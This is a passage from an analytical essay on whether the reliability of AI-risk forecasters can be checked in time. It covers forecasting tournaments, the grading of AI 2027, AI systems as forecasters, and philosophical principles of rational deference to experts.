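A source can serve as a check even if no one has certified it. Roxanne could put a dipstick she has never tested in the tank. It would be a surprising coincidence for a broken gauge and a bad dipstick to agree day after day as the fuel went down, though less surprising if they shared a fault, for instance if the same careless mechanic had marked both scales for a larger tank. Similarly, a colleague who has read the same things as Ada and worries about the same dangers could be wrong in the same way, so his agreement may add little support to her December judgement.

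## Whether reliability about AI can be confirmed in time

Outcomes are the best independent check on a forecaster like Ada, as long as someone else decides whether an event has happened. They don't depend on her judgement, whereas a colleague who agrees with her may share her mistakes. But it takes many outcomes to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, and the most informative outcomes for Ada's disaster forecasts come last.

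### How many settled questions it takes

We can compare two forecasters by how much probability each gave to what happened. Suppose one says 70% and the other says 60%. If the event happens, the result favours the first by 70 to 60, or about 1.17 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by 40 to 30, or about 1.33 to 1. These ratios multiply over independent questions, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are measured in "nats".

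If events of this kind really happen 70% of the time, the forecaster who says 70% gains on the other by an average of

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216 nats

per question. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so she can expect to need about 139 settled questions to reach them. Luck still matters after that many. In about one series of 139 questions in ten, the forecaster who says 60% will be ahead.

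Bigger differences between forecasters show up sooner. Against someone who says 50% every time, the better forecaster needs only about 37 questions. Large disagreements about rare events take even fewer. If disasters like the one Ada forecasts have a 20% chance, about seven independent cases should favor her forecast over Ben's 1% by 20 to 1. If Ben is right, it should take about 17 cases to favor his forecast by the same odds.

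So the main obstacle to checking Ada, more than the statistics, is that nobody can observe seven independent histories of AI up to 2040. There will be only one. A disaster in it would favour Ada over Ben by 20 to 1, but that evidence would come too late. If there is no disaster by 2040, that will favour Ben by only 1.24 to 1. Checking every year doesn't help much either. If both think the yearly risk is constant from the end of 2026, four years without a disaster will favour Ben by about 1.06 to 1.

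The figure of 139 also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. When AI progresses faster than people expected, it tends to beat expectations in mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. Someone who simply expected fast progress then does well on all these questions for one reason. By the standard formula for averages, n questions whose results all have a correlation of r with each other are worth about

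n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With 139 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never rise above ten.

### Chance success among many forecasters

With a thousand coin-tossers and ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one person gets all ten right is

1 − (1 − 1/1024)^1000 ≈ 62%

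A perfect record is much better evidence of skill if someone singled out the forecaster before the questions settled. A forecaster picked in advance from the thousand would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right by luck. Someone who hears only about the winner will overestimate that forecaster's skill.

More questions also help distinguish skill from luck. If everyone in the crowd calls twenty coin tosses, the chance that anyone gets them all right is only about one in a thousand. But many people have published guesses about AI, each on very few questions, so some will have impressive records by luck. Someone who becomes famous for predicting one surprising advance was noticed because the prediction came true, just as a coin-tosser with a lucky streak would be.

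### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct attempt to test whether short-run accuracy is evidence of long-run accuracy is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular threats to humanity or superforecasters, whom organisers had selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They forecast events up to 2100, including catastrophes caused by AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

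AI did better than most participants had expected. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four results that AI systems had achieved by then.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Odds in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
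| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If that was the only thing that mattered, the four together count for about as much as any one of them, between 2 and 4 to 1 in favour of the experts. If the results were independent, we could multiply the odds in the last column, which would give about 65 to 1.

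The experts' advantage also disappears across the full set of 38 questions, where the two groups were almost equally accurate. Expecting faster progress helped the experts on AI, but they may have lost their advantage partly because they expected rapid progress in other technologies too. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, further from the actual price of $7.50 than the superforecasters' median of $4.50.

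Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly, so it was easy for the simple rules to be accurate.

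This makes it harder for such a record to establish Ada's reliability. There is no trend in large AI disasters for her to extend, so her forecast depends on a different kind of judgement. The tournament hasn't yet shown that its participants have such judgement, even on questions a few years ahead.

It also provided little help in choosing between people like Ada and people like Ben. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold consistently different views about these risks from the least accurate quarter.

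The result may mean that short-run skill has nothing to do with views about long-run risk, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a connection. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest comes from luck. The researchers should then expect to see a correlation of about 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. So the result doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant, but a minister who had read the scores in 2025 couldn't have used them to decide whose estimate of AI risk to believe.

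### Forecasts made in 2025

Since then, people have scored many more forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey from the Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was hardly typical. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

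| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
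| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were remarkably accurate, and the ranges look fairly well calibrated except those for revenue. But more than a hundred people gave a range for each question, and all the ranges for a question were tested against a single outcome. The low hit rate for revenue is therefore evidence that the respondents shared a mistake about one thing, not that they are generally overconfident.

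The comparison most relevant to Ada and Ben is between respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 and those who expected this later. The second group scored very slightly better on the benchmarks related to AI research, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). So a year of results did not help settle a major disagreement about the future of AI.

Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031 when he debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Erdil's main reason is that he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing human workers, rather than that he expects slow progress on them. No benchmark score can settle whether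 he is right about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up a larger and more permanent source of settled forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Benjamin Todd, a writer and panel member, reviewed the forecasts that had settled or that events had overtaken by October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found mostly underestimates of AI progress.

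His own forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

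The panel also forecast an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most panellists expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

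Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected those leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done quite well. But he worked out this rule after seeing the results, and it hasn't been tested in a period when AI progress slows down. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large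 effects on GDP and employment by now, which matters to sceptics.

Todd traces many of his own misses to one uncertainty. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend did continue, and anyone who had expected it to would have beaten nearly everybody on many benchmarks. Most of that success would come from being right about a single question, so it wouldn't prove that they were better forecasters.

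People with good records of forecasting AI have still been surprised by later progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 people in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her August review, adds an example from gaming. She had doubted that AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old in 2026 without special training, but by August it apparently had.

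Cotra compared very well with other forecasters in 2025, and anyone who gives probabilities expects some of them to look bad, so it would be unfair to call her unreliable on this basis. But anyone who had identified her in January as one of the most accurate AI forecasters, and relied on her forecasts about software, would have underestimated the pace of progress as everyone else did.

### Grading AI 2027

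The best-known detailed forecast in the field is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows AI month by month, from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. For each quantity, it estimates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule.

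They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and an update using data up to July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction.

The individual results are more mixed than the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had a leading company reaching that valuation in June. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace expected from the central trajectory of the project's model, but at only 66% of the pace expected from the curve in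 the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo group related predictions into categories before averaging, which puts the pace between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, and to their credit, that choice makes their own scenario look worse. But they graded their own predictions, and someone else might have chosen different categories. RAND's review found that the field lacks independent validation of influential models, and Sarma and colleagues recommend having outsiders compare such models' predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

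Measuring the pace of events against a forecast also doesn't score the forecast's probabilities. *AI 2027* describes one possible future in detail, and it was meant as roughly the most likely path, not as a median expectation. We can say how far reality departed from that path, but not whether the path was given the right probability.

The months they graded are the least controversial part of *AI 2027*. The scenario is alarming because of a "takeoff" during 2027, in which AI goes from doing all of a company's programming to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and somewhat later if investment in computing power and staff grows more slowly. But this calculation changes only the date of the takeoff and assumes that it will happen. Erdil could accept every benchmark figure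 for 2025 and still deny that any takeoff is coming. The grading is good evidence about how well the scenario's writers understood the near future of AI, but it does little to settle the dispute about the takeoff.

### AI systems as forecasters

If the problem is a shortage of scored forecasts, AI systems might help, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests these systems. Half of its questions are about data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and similar websites, where people have already bet on or forecast the answer.

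In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by accuracy. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. On the overall ranking, its difference in accuracy from the superforecasters could easily have been luck (p = 0.41), and the institute describes the results as evidence that AI has reached parity, not that it is better.

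Metaculus, a forecasting website, also compares people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, far too little to be sure that they were really ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the two are equally good, though. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, where the gap was 1.25 points, the data were compatible with AI being almost five points behind or more than two ahead.

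Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench result. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports participants' concern about comparing them with AI forecasts on different questions. One superforecaster argued, as in the coin-tossing example, that if researchers test enough systems, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also raises the possibility that the systems mostly copy market prices. The institute itself had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had been given.

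Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined both complaints using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. Participants on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so Dominus could test whether the forecasts add anything to that price. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries across the 527 tests.

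This comparison is slightly harsh because the scores use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price the participants had seen. Still, most entries did badly by either standard. Without the market price, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. When they could see the price, they scored 68.1, but copying it unchanged would have scored 70.93. So nearly all their apparent skill came from other people's forecasts, which Eder and Brössel's condition on track records is meant to exclude.

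Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair here because other people had named both in July, before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose in 2024 before any of the questions had settled. It is less convincing for Cassi, which people were talking about in July because it led the leaderboard. It led partly because of its results on the same settled questions, so it wasn't picked in advance.

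The superforecasters' result is therefore better evidence than its p-value alone suggests, but it comes from 39 people answering one set of questions, 57 of which had settled. On those 57, their average Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. The evidence that they can beat a public price is still modest, even though they may well be the best group in the world at this kind of forecasting.

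Short contests provide even weaker evidence of reliability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. In one season, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, but the post treats this as a tie because such competitions involve so much luck.

AI systems may forecast ordinary questions as well as the best people do, but both seem to misjudge AI in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it apparently did so a few months later. One such miss would be unremarkable, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time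 in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a fault. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem, and they might be right if all these misses reflect one unexpected acceleration.

Agreement between superforecasters and AI systems is not independent confirmation of a forecast about AI. The systems learn from human writing and often have access to human forecasts, so both could easily be wrong for the same reasons.

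### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

We can say with some confidence that superforecasters and the best AI systems are reliable on general questions that look no more than a few years ahead, at least compared with the public. Some people have also done well on near-term questions about AI. Nobody has confirmed anyone's reliability about long-run outcomes such as a large AI disaster, because no such question has been settled in a way that could test it.

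Short-run reliability is still some evidence of the long-run kind. A person who takes account of how often similar things happen, notices when she is overconfident and changes her mind for good reasons has habits that should help at any distance. Suppose, as before, that one in ten forecasters like Ada is reliable about disasters. Say that 80% of the reliable ones have good records on near-term AI questions, and that 40% of the others do too. Then Ada's good record raises the probability that she is reliable to

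(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

and her overall probability of a disaster, which was 6.5%, to about 7.7%. But Ben's record is just as good, so the same reasoning counts in his favour. The records give a minister a reason to listen to either of them before a stranger, and no reason to choose one over the other.

There are also reasons to expect short-run forecasting skill to carry over badly to long-run questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that people improve at short-run questions by repeatedly predicting, checking and adjusting, which they can't do for questions that take decades to settle. Short-run practice might even teach habits that hurt long-run forecasts. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than people think works well for predictions about next month but may mislead over twenty years. The superforecasters'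 errors about AI look much like what this habit would produce, and they appeared within three years.

Forecasting skill doesn't always transfer between types of question with the same time horizon, either. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election, than on ordinary ones. Governments often need conditional forecasts, because they want to know what a policy would change.

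The institute is now trying to study such questions with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it again as often as they like. If a forecaster says that some disaster has a 20% chance in a given position, researchers can play on from there a hundred times and count how often it happens. Ada's forecast can't be checked this way. But success would only show that someone can estimate probabilities in a game with fixed rules, and the main disagreement about AI is over what the rules are.

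A more promising approach is to look for near-term events that people like Ada and Ben disagree about, or that they agree would change their minds. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. When they imagined tests showing that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their median answers were close, at 20.5% and 18%. They agreed that AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench wouldn't be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027.

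AI did pass the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but by their own account this shouldn't have changed much. Results on month-long projects would be a better test. But they would mainly be evidence about how fast AI research is going, and Ada and Ben might agree on that yet still disagree about whether it leads to disaster.

Some forecasting mistakes can be detected before the outcome is known. A forecaster may revise her estimate a lot when she learns something new, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision. If she expects next year's news to make her think that AI is moving faster, she should think so already. People who have revised their AI forecasts in the same direction year after year have therefore probably been making an avoidable error. Forecasts can also be tested for consistency. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a survey frames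 a question about the arrival of advanced AI can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Tests like these can expose an unreliable forecaster in time, but passing them doesn't prove that a forecaster is reliable. Ben could say 1% every year, however anyone words the question, and be wrong each time.

Direct evidence about longer forecasts will take a few more years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how its panel has begun to update its forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, so researchers can at least track the same groups' revisions. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The result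 will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

The 2030 results should also show whether people who are accurate over eight years view long-run risks differently from those who aren't. That would be much closer to what a minister needs to know about Ada and Ben. But if the forecasters who expect AGI within a few years are right, the results will come too late to improve many decisions.

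## Whom it is rational to defer to

A minister who has to decide before the 2030 results come in must rely on someone's judgement. Deferring to someone means adopting their judgement, or moving towards it, because it is theirs. The minister would benefit from adopting Ada's forecasts about AI disasters, because they are in fact reliable, but it doesn't follow that the minister has any reason to adopt them.

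### Trust with and without reasons

Nearly everyone defers to experts most of the time. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 years of combined work collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thinks it is rational to rely on others like this. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, then B has a good reason to believe it too, even if B couldn't follow A's reasoning. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

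A can't satisfy this condition just by being reliable, because it concerns B's reasons. If B can't find out who the experts are, Hardwig writes, "rational deference becomes impossible." If even the best experts disagree, B should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some basis that isn't rational. That advice suits belief and disbelief better than probabilities, since a minister who can't choose between 20% and 1% can still settle on a probability in between.

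An externalist might require less. In a later paper Hardwig called trust in experts "at least partially blind", though Goldman notes that Hardwig still thought it could give people knowledge. If the minister simply believes Ada, the belief comes from a reliable source, and a reliabilist could say that this is enough to justify it, as it seems to be for a young child who believes her parents.

But the minister could easily have believed someone else. Suppose 100 people forecast AI disasters with equal confidence, ten of them are reliable, and the minister picks Ada because she gave a good talk. If giving a good talk has nothing to do with accuracy, a minister who chooses this way has a 90% chance of picking an unreliable forecaster. Although "believe Ada" is a reliable method, the minister's method seems better described as "believe whoever gives a good talk", which is unreliable. A child,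 by contrast, can believe nearly everyone and seldom go wrong because, as Goldman points out, the first adults she hears mostly talk about things that both of them can see.

So an externalist has her own grounds for denying that the minister is justified. She could insist on describing what the minister does as "believe Ada", but then the minister is justified only because he happened to choose well. Her best example of justified deference would be a minister with an unexplained gift for spotting good forecasters, like Nour's gift for spotting racists. But it is hard to see how anyone could have acquired that gift for forecasters of AI disasters.

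Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold versions of the view that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well be entitled to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. But this entitlement can't settle a disagreement. If the minister may believe Ada because she said 20%, the minister may equally believe Ben because he said 1%, but can't believe both.

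### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often can't judge experts' arguments directly, but she may be able to judge how a debate between them goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them without knowing much. The minister could learn from a debate that a forecaster is ignorant of AI. A debate is less likely to help the minister decide between Ada and Ben, who have presumably heard each other's objections and have answers ready.

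Agreement from other experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Let H be some claim about AI, and let X and Y be the events that two forecasters come to believe it. Together they favour H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

to 1. Suppose each forecaster believes such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. One forecaster's belief then favours H by 4 to 1, and two forecasters who judge independently favour it by 16 to 1. But suppose the second is just as likely to go along with the first when she is wrong as when she is right. The second fraction is then 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The same is true of a guru's thousand followers. Goldman rejects a suggestion by the philosopher John Pollock that we may assume independence until we learn otherwise, because people in one field are usually influenced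 by the same few colleagues. That is surely true of people who forecast AI, many of whom read the same scenarios and reports.

Appraisals and credentials depend on somebody whose expertise people have already checked. Astronomers with a record of successful predictions can train other astronomers and vouch for them. Nobody has a record of successfully predicting large AI disasters, so recommendations in this field can't be traced back to an expert who has been checked, much as on Nguyen's cognitive islands.

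Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A minister can find out who pays a forecaster, and should give less weight to a company employee who says the company's products are safe, or to a campaigner whose funding depends on alarm. But such evidence mainly gives the minister reasons to discount people, and it doesn't favour either Ada or Ben if both are disinterested.

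Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but Ada's and Ben's are equally good. The minister can use records, interests and sometimes arguments to shorten the list of people worth hearing, but Ada and Ben will both stay on it.

### The reflection principle

Philosophers have also tried to say exactly what it is to treat someone's probabilities as an expert's. The simplest proposal is the expert reflection principle:

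P(q | the expert's credence in q is x) = x

P is the listener's probability, q is any proposition, and a credence is a degree of belief. If the minister learns that the expert gives rain a 70% chance, the minister should too. If the minister thinks the expert's figure is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, the minister should use the average, 80%.

The reflection principle fails when the expert isn't sure that she is the expert. Suppose the expert is either Ada or Ben. It is Ada, but she is only 60% sure of this. Let q be the proposition that the expert has exactly the credences Ada actually has. Ada gives q 60%, and Ben, whose credences are different, gives it 30%. If the minister learns that the expert's credence in q is 60%, she can work out that the expert is Ada and should be certain of q. But under the reflection principle, she should be only 60% sure of it.

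Elga (2013) proves the general result for a principle about which credences are rational, in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*. Anyone who follows the principle must be certain that a person with the rational credences would have no doubt about which credences are rational. Yet such doubt is often reasonable. In one of Elga's examples, ground control warns a pilot that his air will probably run low on oxygen, which would impair his reasoning without his noticing. The air stays normal and the pilot reasons perfectly, but he should still wonder whether his reasoning is impaired. Ada is in a similar position once she has read about all the confident people who were wrong about AI.

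Elga also uses a version of Williamson's clock. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) objects that this criticism of reflection overlooks the usual view that ideal reasoners make random errors but not systematic ones. But the proof needs only an expert who has some doubt about herself, not a clock.

### Elga's revision

Elga replaces the principle with

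P(q | the expert's credences are c) = c(q | the expert's credences are c)

where c is a complete set of credences. On the assumption that Ada is the expert, the listener should believe what Ada would believe if she learned that she was the expert. The reason is that the listener is assuming something Ada doesn't know. In the same way, a listener who assumes that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow shouldn't copy the expert's present forecast of rain, but the forecast she would make if she knew about the umbrellas.

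The revision matters for someone as modest as Ada. She discounted her method's 20% to 6.5% to allow for the chance that she is unreliable. If the minister assumes that she is reliable, the discount no longer applies and the minister should use 20%. A minister who heard only the 6.5% and averaged it with Ben's 1% would get 3.75%, which counts the doubt about Ada twice, once in her own figure and once in the weight on Ben.

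The revised principle seems right, but satisfying it isn't enough to make deference rational. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that a listener can satisfy it with an "anti-expert". Suppose the listener gives 50% each to AI being dangerous and AI being safe, and knows that the "expert" gives 80% to whichever is false. If the expert were told that his credences are the expert's, he could work out the truth, and so could the listener if she learned his credences. Their conditional probabilities therefore match, as the principle requires. But nobody should let him bet for them, because he is certain to choose the losing side.

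### The trust condition

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let her make your decisions, at least on the questions where you defer to her. Their first attempt to put this in terms of probabilities is

P(q | the expert's credence in q is at least t) ≥ t

If you learn that an expert is confident of something, you should be at least that confident yourself. The anti-expert fails this test, since a listener who learns that he gives "dangerous" 80% will be sure that AI is safe. Ada passes the test for q, the proposition that caused trouble for reflection. On learning that Ada's credence in q is at least 60%, the minister becomes certain of q, which is more than the 60% the test requires.

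This condition still isn't quite strong enough, because a listener can satisfy it for every proposition and not want the expert to bet for her. In one such example, a bet pays 29 in one situation, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in a third. Every person who might be the expert would accept it, but the listener expects to lose 0.26. Dorst and colleagues extend the condition from probabilities to estimates of any quantity, such as the value of a bet, so that if the expert's estimate is at least t, the listener's should be too. They prove that a listener will always be willing to let the expert decide if and only if she satisfies this "total trust" condition.

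They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every measure in a broad class. A single measure isn't enough, because you can expect the expert to get a better Brier score than you on every proposition and still fail even the first trust condition. The person with the better Brier score may therefore not be the one you want making a particular decision.

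### Weighing Ada against Ben

None of these principles identifies the expert. They tell the minister what to believe *given* what the expert believes, and the minister's evidence has to supply the rest. Suppose the minister thinks that either Ada's 20% or Ben's 1% is the right figure, and gives Ada's a probability of w. The minister's own probability of a disaster is then

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 1%

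With equal weight on the two forecasters, this is 10.5%. With 80% on Ada, it is 16.2%.

Ada's actual reliability doesn't appear in the formula. If she had got her 20% by rolling dice, but the minister's evidence about her were the same, the answer would still be 10.5%. Her reliability can change the minister's probability only by changing the evidence, for example by giving her better scores than Ben or better answers to his objections.

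It may also be that neither of them is reliable. Given their good records on near-term questions, each had about an 18% chance of being reliable about disasters. Suppose that at most one of them is, and that the minister would say 5% if neither were. The minister's probability is then

0.18 × 20% + 0.18 × 1% + 0.64 × 5% ≈ 7%

This is probably a fairer estimate than 10.5%, though it depends heavily on the 5%, which comes from neither forecaster.

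### An unknown expert among many

If forecasting questions keep getting resolved, a listener can do almost as well as the best forecaster without knowing in advance who that is. Suppose N forecasters answer the same series of questions. The listener starts by giving each a weight of 1/N and uses the weighted average of their forecasts as her own. After each result, she updates the weights by Bayes' rule: she multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

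We can measure accuracy with the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and they add up over questions. For each forecaster i, let Lᵢ be the product of the probabilities she gave to the actual outcomes, so that her total score is ln Lᵢ. Let M be the same product for the listener.

On the first question, the listener gives the outcome the plain average of the forecasters' probabilities. On the second, she uses the rescaled weights, which means dividing by the total of the new weights. That total is exactly the probability she gave to the first outcome, so it cancels when we multiply her two probabilities together. The same thing happens at every later step, which leaves

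M = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

None of these terms is negative, so their sum is at least as large as the biggest of them, L_best. Therefore

M ≥ L_best / N

ln M ≥ ln L_best − ln N

With N forecasters, the listener's total score is at most ln N below the best forecaster's. For 100 forecasters, that is 4.6 nats, or less than 0.005 nats per question over 1,000 questions. The bound holds even if the questions are not independent and none of the forecasters is good.

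Until some questions are settled, however, the weights are all still 1/N and the listener's forecast is only the average. If Ada says 20% and 99 others say 1%, the average is 1.19%. If the disaster then happens, the listener will have given it about a seventeenth of the probability that Ada did, and will score 2.8 nats lower than her. That is within the guarantee, which is weak for a single question because it ensures only that the listener gives the outcome at least a hundredth of the probability that the best forecaster gave it.

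She could take her starting weights from near-term AI questions instead, but Ada and Ben would still get the same weight.

### Whether superforecasters' views on AI should move anyone

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much weight to give superforecasters, many of whom are less worried about AI than they are. Some think superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. They would defer to people with good track records on the subject in question, to people who have come through strong selection in a field where others can check the answers, such as mathematicians, or to someone who kept changing their minds with sound arguments. In their view, superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI, because they have repeatedly underestimated its progress and often know little about the arguments for serious risk.

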